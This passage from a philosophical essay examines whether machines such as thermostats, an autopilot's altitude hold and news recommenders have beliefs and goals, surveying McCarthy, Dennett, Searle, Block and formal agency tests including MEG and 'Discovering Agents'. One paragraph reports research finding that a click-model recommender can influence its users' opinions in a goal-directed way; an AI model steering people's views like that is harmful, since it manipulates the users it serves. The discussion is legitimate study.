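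To keep such ascriptions from becoming arbitrary, McCarthy gives criteria for judging them. Let *B*(*s*, *p*) mean that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Many assignments *B* are possible, and the criteria apply to each assignment as a whole. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, be as consistent as possible, and change in reasonable ways, for instance in response to observation. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, the one that ascribes fewer beliefs is better, so a stone that doesn't change or do anything gets none.

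By these criteria, three beliefs are enough for a thermostat because it has only a few things to do, but altitude hold needs many more. It commands a climb of 1,000 feet per minute when it is 200 feet low and about 135 when it is 27 feet low, so the single belief "I am too low" can't account for what it does. The most economical assignment that explains the behaviour needs a separate belief for every altitude the system can register, which makes the list of beliefs a list of the possible values of one stored number.

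McCarthy has a better case for ascribing beliefs to a machine when its state is hard to observe. He describes a time-sharing system, a program that divides a computer among many users, and supposes that it refuses to run someone's job. Perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A technician can often test these hypotheses while knowing surprisingly little about the inner workings of the program, which other people may have written years before. McCarthy adds that even a technician with the complete program may not know its present state, and that a simulation might be far too slow to help.

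His own heating system is a less convincing example. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another that the water was. Neither was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. The mental vocabulary does distinguish a false reading from a failed response, but so do the phrases "faulty sensor" and "stuck valve", which also identify the part that needs repair.

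McCarthy would also call an output a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. Altitude hold meets this condition if its target counts as an intention. With a target of 4,900 feet instead of 5,000, the system would command an aircraft at 4,800 feet to climb at 500 feet per minute instead of 1,000. McCarthy's condition resembles the standard account, on which the right mental states have to cause the behaviour, but the only difficult question is whether the target counts as an intention.

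### Dennett's stances as procedures

McCarthy thought that Dennett's reasons for ascribing mental states to machines were very similar to his own, though he suspected that Dennett credited chess programs with too much. Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances are three procedures for making predictions. Each requires different information and gives a different kind of answer, as the table shows for an aircraft 200 feet below its target.

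| Stance | What the predictor needs | What the predictor does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the parts and the laws of physics | Calculates how the state will change | Voltages, elevator angle and flight path from moment to moment |
| Design | What the parts are for and how they fit together | Assumes that they work, and deduces what the system will do | A climb at 1,000 ft/min that eases off as the error shrinks |
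| Intentional | The system's situation and its purposes | Assumes that it is rational, and deduces what it should do | A climb |

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett explains the intentional strategy. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. These are usually the relevant truths that its experience has made available to it. She works out its desires in a similar way. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

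The main practical advantage of the stance is that the predictor doesn't have to know how the system works inside. Someone who has never seen the code of a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen. But the assumption of rationality can fail. A program with a bug may not take the queen, and the predictor then has to examine the design or the physics to find out why.

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, the philosopher Norman Malcolm argues that predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals differs in logic from predicting it physically. He says a neurophysiological explanation relies on a contingent law, such as that an organism in a certain brain state will make a certain movement. An explanation by purpose relies on the principle that whoever has a goal, and believes that some behaviour is required to reach it, will behave that way. Malcolm holds that this principle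 isn't a contingent law. If he is right, the principle itself gives no information about aircraft or chess programs, and any real information in an intentional prediction has to come from the particular beliefs and goals the predictor ascribes. That explains why it is easy to find a belief and a desire that fit a machine's behaviour after the fact.

### What a lower-level description misses

Dennett also claims that the intentional stance reveals something even a perfect physicist would miss. In "True Believers", he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do by calculating the motions of their particles. When a stockbroker orders shares, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But unless they see him as a person placing an order, they won't notice that countless other movements, made while telephoning or writing the order, would have had the same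 effect on the market.

In another of Dennett's examples, a Martian and a human compete to make a prediction. The human hears a woman's side of a telephone call and gathers that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and the human's success looks like magic to it.

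In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains more exactly what the Martians overlook. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item. He illustrates this with pictures of black and white bars that contain varying amounts of random noise.

For example, suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white, so that listing them all takes 900 bits. A rule for drawing the bars takes 50 bits, but it gets 9 of the dots wrong. Listing each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to number 900 places, so the exceptions take 90 bits. The rule and its exceptions together take 140 bits instead of 900, so the pattern is real even though the rule is sometimes wrong. If noise has flipped each dot with a probability of one half, nothing of the bars is left, and the rule saves nothing.

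Describing people by their beliefs and desires is supposed to work like the rule for the bars. The description predicts people imperfectly, but it is far shorter than a description of every neuron. Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of them are. People can build a computer out of these cells, so they could build one that plays chess. An observer who knows the rule could predict the computer's moves by working out the state of every cell, or could ignore the cells and predict that it will make the best chess move.

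McCarthy had used the same grid in 1979 to make a similar point about robots made of Life cells. These robots can know the complete physics of their world, but they can't simulate it as fast as it happens. He claimed, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to its rivals. If he is right, human ignorance of physics isn't the only reason such ascriptions are needed.

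### What the intentional stance adds for altitude hold

In an ordinary climb, and even when the barometer gives a false altitude, the intentional stance adds no predictions about altitude hold to those of the design stance. Their predictions differ when the usual means of reaching the goal fails. Suppose the elevator jams while the aircraft is sinking. A human pilot who wanted to stay at 5,000 feet would try something else, such as increasing engine power. So would an autopilot that literally wanted to be at 5,000 feet and knew how aircraft fly. But the simple altitude hold has no connection to the throttle and will keep sending commands to the jammed elevator, so the prediction that the intentional stance adds in this case is false.

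A defender could deny that the autopilot has any beliefs about engines, but only the design would justify that denial, as with the climb into a stall. By Dennett's standard in "Real Patterns", the control law is already a short description of what the altitude hold does, and adding beliefs makes the description longer.

The stance is more useful for the program that picks a reader's news. Suppose a reader looks up bicycles for her nephew's birthday, and for weeks afterwards the program offers her articles about racing, helmets and cycle lanes. "It thinks she is a cyclist" explains these choices together, predicts others, and suggests that she could change them by reading about something else. The state behind the choices may be spread over thousands of learned numbers, with no single entry for cycling. The functional description "it has classified her as a cyclist" explains much the same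 behaviour, but here "it thinks" saves some effort and doesn't obviously mislead.

### The lectern that wants to stay where it is

If anyone can call a thing rational and then choose beliefs and desires to suit what it does, it seems that everything has beliefs and desires. Dennett raises this problem himself in "True Believers". We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, so it acts rationally by staying put.

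He answers that the ascription adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and they could invent the desire only because they knew this. With people, and with some animals and machines, the intentional stance yields predictions that nobody could practically make in another way. McCarthy's economy criterion also rules out ascribing beliefs to the lectern, since an assignment with no beliefs accounts for its behaviour equally well.

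This is a good reply, but it excludes more than lecterns. It also excludes a speed bump that "wants" cars to slow down and, more or less, the altitude hold. Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats as a limiting case, though he warned that those beliefs are very meagre. But on his own reasoning, the thermostat differs from the lectern mainly in having a few states to describe, and describing them as beliefs is just as unnecessary.

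### Searle's thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle thought the approach confused a way of talking with a fact. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three, much the same as those in his paper, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

Searle set out his objection more fully in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, while someone who says "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn needs water and behaves in some ways as if it were thirsty. Searle calls the lawn's case "as-if" intentionality and insists it is not a kind of intentionality. If behaving as if one had goals were enough for having them, water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom by cleverly seeking the easiest route.

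Dennett can exclude the water on the same grounds as the lectern, since we can already predict its path from gravity and the shape of the ground. But that doesn't answer Searle's main point. Even if treating a storm as wanting to reach the coast helped someone forecast its path, it wouldn't follow that the storm wanted anything.

More fundamentally, Dennett denies that there is a further fact of the kind Searle has in mind. He imagines engineers gradually improving a thermostat. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that nothing inside it concerns rooms in particular, and the same switch could regulate the water in a tank. Altitude hold is similar, since the same control loop could run a pump to keep a tank at constant pressure. As engineers add sensors and more ways of responding, the device's states become suited to one kind of environment and hardly any other. Dennett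 holds that there is no point in this series at which real belief begins, and that human beings are just much further along it.

McCarthy (1983), in *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, planned a similar argument, in which he would elaborate a thermostat until it became hard to describe what was known about it without mental terms. The series shows that there may be no sharp boundary between things with mental states and things without them, but it doesn't follow that the first thermostat has any, just as the lack of a sharp boundary between hills and mountains doesn't make every hill a small mountain. Searle ties real mental states to consciousness, which gives him a reason to deny that more sensors alone would ever be enough. Someone who thinks that an unconscious creature could have beliefs won't accept that reason.

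### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave in exactly the same way even if only one of them was intelligent. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), he describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. In conversation, the machine would seem as intelligent as its programmers, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

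The machine is a problem for Dennett because the intentional stance would predict its behaviour perfectly. If successful prediction were enough for having beliefs, the machine would believe whatever its side of the conversation implied.

The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If a person had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible conversations after 20 turns, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that talks well for an hour must work out its replies in some more compact way than storing every conversation, so good conversation remains strong evidence of some organised process inside. Block can accept this, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence consists in behaving in a certain way, and a machine that is possible in principle is enough to refute that claim.

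Block seems right about this, and his example shows that a system's internal workings matter to what it is. But they matter less for simple artefacts. Engineers could replace the multiplication in an altitude hold with a 201-entry table that lists the climb rate for every error from −1,000 to +1,000 feet in steps of 10. At those errors, the autopilot would command exactly the same climb rates as before. Hardly anyone would say that it had lost its beliefs, which suggests that it had little that counted as belief to begin with.

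### Whether the agency is in the observer

The 1943 paper called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed at a goal, and Dennett's stances are strategies that someone adopts. Both are therefore open to the objection that agency exists only in the observer's interpretation. People do see agents where there are none, and in such cases the attribution reflects the observer more than the system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, whose participants watched moving triangles and circles and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. It also cites ELIZA, an early chatbot that users credited with understanding because of superficial cues.

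Dennett's account of patterns answers part of the complaint. Whether a short description fits a system's behaviour doesn't depend on whether anybody has thought of it. The pattern in the stockbroker's order exists even though the Martians miss it. An observer who ascribes goals to the Heider and Simmel triangles can also be wrong, because if the ascription yields no correct predictions about how they will move next, she has found no pattern in their behaviour. But the triangles might pass this test if the animator planned their movements as a chase, in which case the pattern would be real but the goals would be the animator's.

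Dennett accepts that two people may use different sets of beliefs and desires to predict the same person, each making different mistakes, and he thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right. This is easier to accept about a news program than about a friend. Suppose one engineer says the program thinks the reader is a cyclist, and another says it thinks she is shopping for a cyclist. They can compare predictions, and if neither does better, there may be nothing left to settle about what the program thinks, whereas the reader knows which is true of her.

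## Formal tests for telling agents from devices

Engineers who describe the news program differently can compare how well their descriptions predict what it does. Since 2018, researchers at DeepMind and several British universities have tried to use such comparisons to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent. Their tests give different results even for machines as simple as a thermostat, largely because of choices the tester has to make in advance.

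### A worked comparison

An invented robot shows how the arithmetic works. It moves around a building and can go in one of four directions at each step. An observer suspects that it is trying to reach its charger. On that hypothesis she can work out the best move each time, and she gives it a probability of 0.9 to allow for mistakes. The robot makes the best move ten times in a row. A rival hypothesis, that the robot moves at random, gives each move a probability of 0.25. The ratio between the two predictions is

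(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ = 3.6¹⁰ ≈ 366,000

If the observer first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now consider the agent hypothesis about 366,000 times as probable as the random one.

The number is so large because random movement predicts the robot's moves poorly. Suppose the charger emits a signal. The robot may then be following a fixed feedback rule that makes it turn towards the signal and roll forward. This rule also gives each of the ten moves a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 1, and another thousand moves like these would not help her choose between the two descriptions.

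She needs a situation in which the agent model and the rule predict different things, so she puts a box across the robot's usual route. In each of three trials, the robot backs out and goes around through another room. This detour has a probability of 0.8 under the agent model but only 0.05 under the rule, because a robot following the rule would normally keep pushing against the box. The ratio is now (0.8 / 0.05)³ = 16³ = 4,096 in favour of the agent model.

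Tests of the same robot have produced ratios of 366,000, 1 and 4,096. The verdict depends on the rival description and on the situations the observer samples, so a test report that omits either is not very informative.

A defender of the feedback rule could also add the clause "if blocked, back out and try the next doorway". The longer rule predicts the detour as well as the agent model does, so the ratio returns to 1. To prevent endless repairs of this kind, the observer can penalise long descriptions, for instance by halving a description's starting probability for each extra bit. A 12-bit clause would then divide the rule's starting probability by 2¹², or 4,096, cancelling everything it had gained in the three trials. Even two characters of ordinary computer text take up 16 bits. But the agent description has a length too, and it is unclear whether that should include the instructions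 for working out the best route.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, built a test of this kind as a formal counterpart to Dennett's physical and intentional stances. They define a device as a system described directly by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a system described by the function it optimises. Any system can be described in both ways, so the test asks which description predicts better. Each side is a weighted mixture of many models. If the device models together give the observed behaviour a probability *D*, and the agent models together give it *A*, then with equal starting odds

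probability that the system is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

One test used a triangle moving around a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle's next move depends on what is directly in front of it (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are 4²⁴ different devices, more than 200 trillion. The agent models have only four goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of model allow for some mistakes.

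The experimenters moved the triangle themselves and scored each description by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves. A lower score is better, and a difference of *d* means odds of e^*d* to 1.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
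| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The odds for the direct trip to the magenta balloon are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The test also detected a goal in the inefficient trip, even though the triangle pursued it badly. It classified the random moves as those of a device with a probability of 0.92, although neither description fitted them well. The test has no third option, so all the probability is divided between agent and device.

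In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device models scored 64.49 and the ordinary agent models 92.14, which gives odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. But models of agents that can change their minds scored 30.30, and including them in the mixture gives odds of about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. Orseau and his co-authors have good reason to include such agents, since people do switch goals. Even so, adding them reversed a nearly certain result, although the triangle's path was the same.

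The choice of devices matters just as much. A device in this experiment responds only to the square ahead and its own last move, while the agent models use the whole map. A device that sensed the direction of the magenta balloon and turned towards it would probably have predicted the direct trip about as well as the agent model did, as the signal-following rule does for the robot.

The test gives no clear answer for the thermostat. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting", so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". The altitude hold belongs near it, since its control law fits on one line. They classify the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an agent, though it can choose a move without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a long list of apparently arbitrary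 numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A news program with thousands of learned numbers would presumably also count as an agent if "it wants the reader to click" predicts its choices well. A speed bump does the same thing whatever happens, so describing it as having a goal could hardly improve on describing it as a device.

In principle, the device models could include every possible computer program, each weighted by its length. But a programmer could then turn any agent description into a device description by adding a general routine that works out the best action for a goal. Because that routine has a fixed length, the odds in favour of an agent could never rise above a fixed limit, however long anyone watched. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising programs for the time they take to run, but the agent models' planning time is not penalised, so everything may then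 look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest penalising long descriptions of goals more heavily. The correction is reasonable, but it means the test's designer decides how easily things qualify as agents.

### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this approach in *Discovering Agents*. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, no goal can describe them more briefly than a list does. Second, a test that looks only at what a system actually does may mistake luck for purpose. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

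"Discovering Agents" gives a causal definition. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. The definition is meant to capture Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent, because someone who acts to bring about a result should act differently on learning that the action no longer brings it about.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it aimed with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

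0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. The procedure for finding the agent then has three steps:

1. **Change how the world works, one part at a time.** If the cheese is on the right with a probability of only 0.1, aiming left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned of the change will switch. It will also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now carries it the wrong way three times out of four.
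2. **Separate means from ends.** If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to adapt to changes in the ice. Its position was therefore only a means, and the cheese was the end.
3. **Check that the response has a purpose.** If the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the mouse should stop adapting to where the cheese is. Something that keeps responding anyway is responding for some other reason.

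Kenton and his co-authors prove that the procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, given five assumptions. One is that every agent makes the best possible response to every change, which is a strong assumption about a mouse. They illustrate the procedure with thought experiments, so it has no success rate to compare with the scores in the balloon experiment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nevertheless bases its account of "functional agency" on the definition, while acknowledging that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to human beings.

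### The altitude hold with its controls reversed

The altitude hold fails this test dramatically. Suppose a mechanic connects the elevator backwards, so that a command to climb makes the aircraft descend at the same rate. The target is 5,000 feet, the aircraft is at 4,800, and the control law still multiplies the error by 5 per minute. Before the mistake, the error shrank as 200 × e^(−5*t*). Now it grows as

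error = 200 × e^(5*t*)

After 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, the aircraft is 200 × e ≈ 544 feet too low. The autopilot is commanding a climb of about 2,700 feet per minute, but the aircraft is descending at that rate. After 24 seconds the error would be nearly 1,500 feet, although a real aircraft would by then have reached the limits of its controls. Throughout the descent, the autopilot applies the same rule as before.

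A human pilot might make the same mistake for a few seconds, but she would push the other way once she realised what had happened. Kenton and colleagues let the agent learn of the change. The autopilot has no way to take in that information, so testing it without the information is not unfair. An engineer could reverse the sign of the 5 in its memory, but she would then be changing the policy herself.

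An engineer could easily make the autopilot pass this test by adding a routine that compares the commanded climb rate with the measured one and reverses the sign if they have been opposite for two seconds. The improved autopilot would recover from the crossed connection, but if the elevator jammed, it would still never try using the engines. Because it can adapt to one change in the effects of its actions but not another, it seems better to say which changes a system can adapt to than to say that it is or isn't an agent.

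*Discovering Agents* discusses a similar case, in which someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But if its designers had known that the heater would be altered, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The paper therefore counts the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. By the same reasoning, the altitude hold passes the test only when it is considered together with its engineers.

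This correctly identifies where the altitude hold's apparent good sense comes from. Its engineers knew which way the elevator moves the aircraft and chose the sign of the control law accordingly. But an artefact passes the test much too easily when it is assessed together with the people responsible for it. A speed bump together with its council would count as an agent, because the council would stop installing speed bumps if they made drivers go faster, and the council would pass the test without the speed bump.

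Kenton and colleagues treat a program that learns by trial and error in the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy usually isn't one, because it stays fixed after training. Unlike in the thermostat's case, the training process can adapt without a person noticing that something has changed. A news program that keeps learning from clicks can also adapt while in use. Even a program with fixed parameters can adapt to some extent if it receives the results of its earlier attempts as input and tries something else when an attempt fails.

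The causal test can also help identify what a learning program is aiming at. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such a model from records of past clicks. If recommendations began to affect people's opinions differently, the records would change, which would change the model and, in turn, the recommendations. On that reading, the recommender is influencing its users' opinions in a goal-directed way.

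### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The causal test gives a yes or no answer, but only after someone has decided which variables describe events and which describe how the world works. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that this decision is arbitrary. The procedure finds an agent if the causal model of a mouse includes variables for how the world works, but not if an essentially equivalent model leaves them out. They instead propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing some goal predicts its choices, compared with the hypothesis that it chooses at random.

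The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The hypothesis can't just be that the system always makes the best choice, since a clumsy agent may still have a goal. MEG therefore considers every level of competence. For each average utility the system could achieve, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice, this gives an option *a* a probability proportional to

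e^(*β* × expected utility of *a*)

With *β* = 0 the system chooses at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably it chooses the best option. MEG uses whichever *β* predicts the system best:

MEG = average of ln(probability the model gave to the choice) − ln(1 / number of options)

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model gives the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8, so the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random choice gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

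MEG has some sensible properties. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A system scores zero for any goal concerning an outcome it can't affect, and a system with only one option, such as a speed bump, always scores zero. Scores add up over a series of choices, so longer tasks can provide more evidence.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares in which a program has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. The program's score for the intended goal was 2.4 when it made a tenth of its moves at random, 0.20 when it made half at random, and 0.008 when it made nine tenths at random. This is expected, because a program that acts more randomly gives less evidence of having a goal.

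In a second experiment, the program played as well as possible while the goal area grew from one square to four. The scores for the intended goal were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They mostly fell as the area grew because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But when the researchers searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked aimed at those squares in particular. For the one-square goal, the search found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the intended goal. The search should have done at least as well if it could represent that goal, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that it can stop too early and gives only a lower bound.

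The thermostat scores surprisingly well on MEG. With two options, heating on and heating off, and a utility function that rewards moving the temperature towards the setting, a thermostat that always makes the right choice gets the full 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. Yet Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat borderline, and Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. MEG compares a goal only with random behaviour. In the robot example, it corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the first ratio, which is about 12.8, and it would not be lower if the observer discovered the feedback rule.

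If the heater is reversed, the thermostat makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69, because MEG gives a system that consistently minimises a utility function the same score as one that maximises it. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues explain that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident, and suggest adding a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than random. This would show that the reversed thermostat moves the temperature in the wrong direction, but not whether it could correct its behaviour.

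The score also depends on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that behaves predictably can get the maximum score if its own actions count as its goal, so MacDermott and colleagues see little use in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If the tester overlooks the outcome a system really aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also receive very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different surroundings. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking at behaviour under interventions, as the causal test does, might help to separate real goals from ones that happen to fit the behaviour, but they had not yet tried this.

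### Whether the answer depends on a frame of reference

Each of these tests requires the tester to make a choice before reaching a verdict on the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four properties first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

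- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The altitude hold may be the computer, or the computer with its sensors and servos.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on the variables in it, as *Discovering Agents* itself acknowledges. That paper analyses one learning system as two agents, an actor and a critic that advises it, and also accepts a less detailed description of the same system as a single agent.
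- **Goal.** Even a broken thermostat that always gives the same output, 20°, can be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. And a utility function that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour at all. Some further principle has to say which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** The altitude hold changes its command from 1,000 feet per minute to 135 as the error shrinks, which looks like adaptation. But it always gives the same command for the same error, so its rule never adapts.

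The argument shows that a verdict of "agent" is incomplete until someone states the choices behind it. It doesn't follow that one choice is as good as another, although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choices arbitrary. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, it is a fact that the altitude hold fails the reversed-controls test on its own and passes when its engineers are included. Someone who wants to know what the aircraft will do in the next 12 seconds has a good reason to leave the engineers out.

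Physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but Abel and colleagues have nothing comparable yet for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to future work. They suggest that researchers might choose between frames by how well each frame predicts or explains, and if that works, the choice won't be arbitrary.

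### Whether to look inside instead

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. They also object more generally that inferring agency from outward behaviour is circular. If behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it becomes the criterion for agency, and anything that mimics an agent well enough counts as one. They also point out that behaviour can hide a capacity, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

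The poker example doesn't count against the causal test, which depends on what a system would do if conditions were different. The point about mimicry is harder to answer. Block's conversation machine would defeat any test based only on conversation, and an altitude hold that looks up its climb rates in a table would get the same test result as one that multiplies, at every error listed in the table. The tests are not quite circular, though, because someone who defines agency by behaviour and then measures behaviour is being consistent. The dispute is over whether that definition leaves out something that matters, as Searle and Block think it does.

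Kagan and his co-authors propose sorting systems by how they process information:

| Class | How the system turns input into output | Formula, leaving out random noise |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts to the present input, without memory | output = *α* × input, where *α* doesn't depend on the input |
| II | Can remember past inputs, but follows a fixed rule | output = *T*(input) |
| III | Changes its rule as a result of its own activity | output = *T*(input), and the next *T* depends on the present *T* and the output |

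Under this scheme, only systems in Class III can be agents. This condition is meant to be necessary but not sufficient, so the scheme can rule a system out but can't show that it is an agent. The outer layer of the simple altitude hold only multiplies the present error, so it belongs in Class I. The inner layer adds up past errors by a fixed rule, which puts the whole system in Class II and means it is not an agent. A news program that keeps revising how it chooses articles is in Class III, so it could be an agent.

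Thermostats are again hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as examples of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as examples of Class II, but "bang-bang" is engineers' slang for on/off control. McCarthy's thermostat does have a simple memory, because it turns the heat on a degree below its setting and off a degree above. Between those two points, the heat stays on or off, depending on which it was before. The "thermostat" in Kagan and colleagues' simulations switches according to a timer, regardless of its input.

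The simulations compare this switch with two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it earlier. The ordinary version is in Class II, and a version that adjusts its own sensitivity is in Class III. When the researchers fed in a signal that rose in frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adjustable version became more sensitive, while the ordinary one settled to a constant response. With a different signal, the adjustable version's output also fell increasingly out of step with its input. These tests distinguish the three devices, but they measure inputs and outputs, so they are tests of behaviour rather than mechanism. Kagan and colleagues know the mechanism because they wrote the equations.

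Inspecting the system's internals wouldn't remove the observer's choices either. Suppose an engineer makes the altitude hold adjust its own multiplier, so that the 5 in the control law becomes 4 when the aircraft overshoots. An observer can then classify the same circuits in two ways. If the observer counts the multiplier as part of the rule, the rule changes and the autopilot is in Class III. If the observer counts it as another stored number, like the target, a fixed rule governs how all the stored numbers change and the autopilot is in Class II. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar difficulty in the causal test, whose result depended on which variables somebody had labelled as describing how the world works.

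Examining a system's internal workings is still worthwhile when nobody understands the system well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could work out the algorithm a neural network has learned, they might discover which outcomes it aims at and predict what it will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Anyone can already read the simple altitude hold's control law and find the stored target, but philosophers still disagree about whether that target is a goal that the autopilot has.

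## The case that artefacts lack intentions and goals of their own

Philosophers who deny that an autopilot's altitude hold has the goal of being at 5,000 feet rarely dispute how it works. They argue that a stored target is a system's own goal only if the system meets some further condition, such as choosing freely, having a goal that nobody else gave it, keeping itself in existence, or being conscious. Some of their arguments concern only moral agency, so they could succeed without settling whether the autopilot is an agent.

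### Intending to act

Johnson, in *Computer Systems* (2006), lists five conditions that behaviour has to meet to count as an action that people can judge morally:

1. The agent has beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause this behaviour and direct it rationally at some state of the world.
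4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. Altitude hold seems to meet them too, since its commands make the aircraft climb and there are people on board whom the climb can help or harm. Her argument therefore depends on the first condition:

- A moral agent acts from an intending to act, which arises from the agent's freedom.
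- Computers have no mental states, and even if some of their states counted as mental, none would be an intending that arises from freedom.
- Therefore, computers are not moral agents.

She illustrates the role of freedom with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, but Jack, who also has a gun at hand, does not. Johnson thinks the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Two altitude holds can't differ in this way. If they have the same control law, target and reading, and only one commands a climb of 1,000 feet per minute, an engineer will look for a fault in the other.

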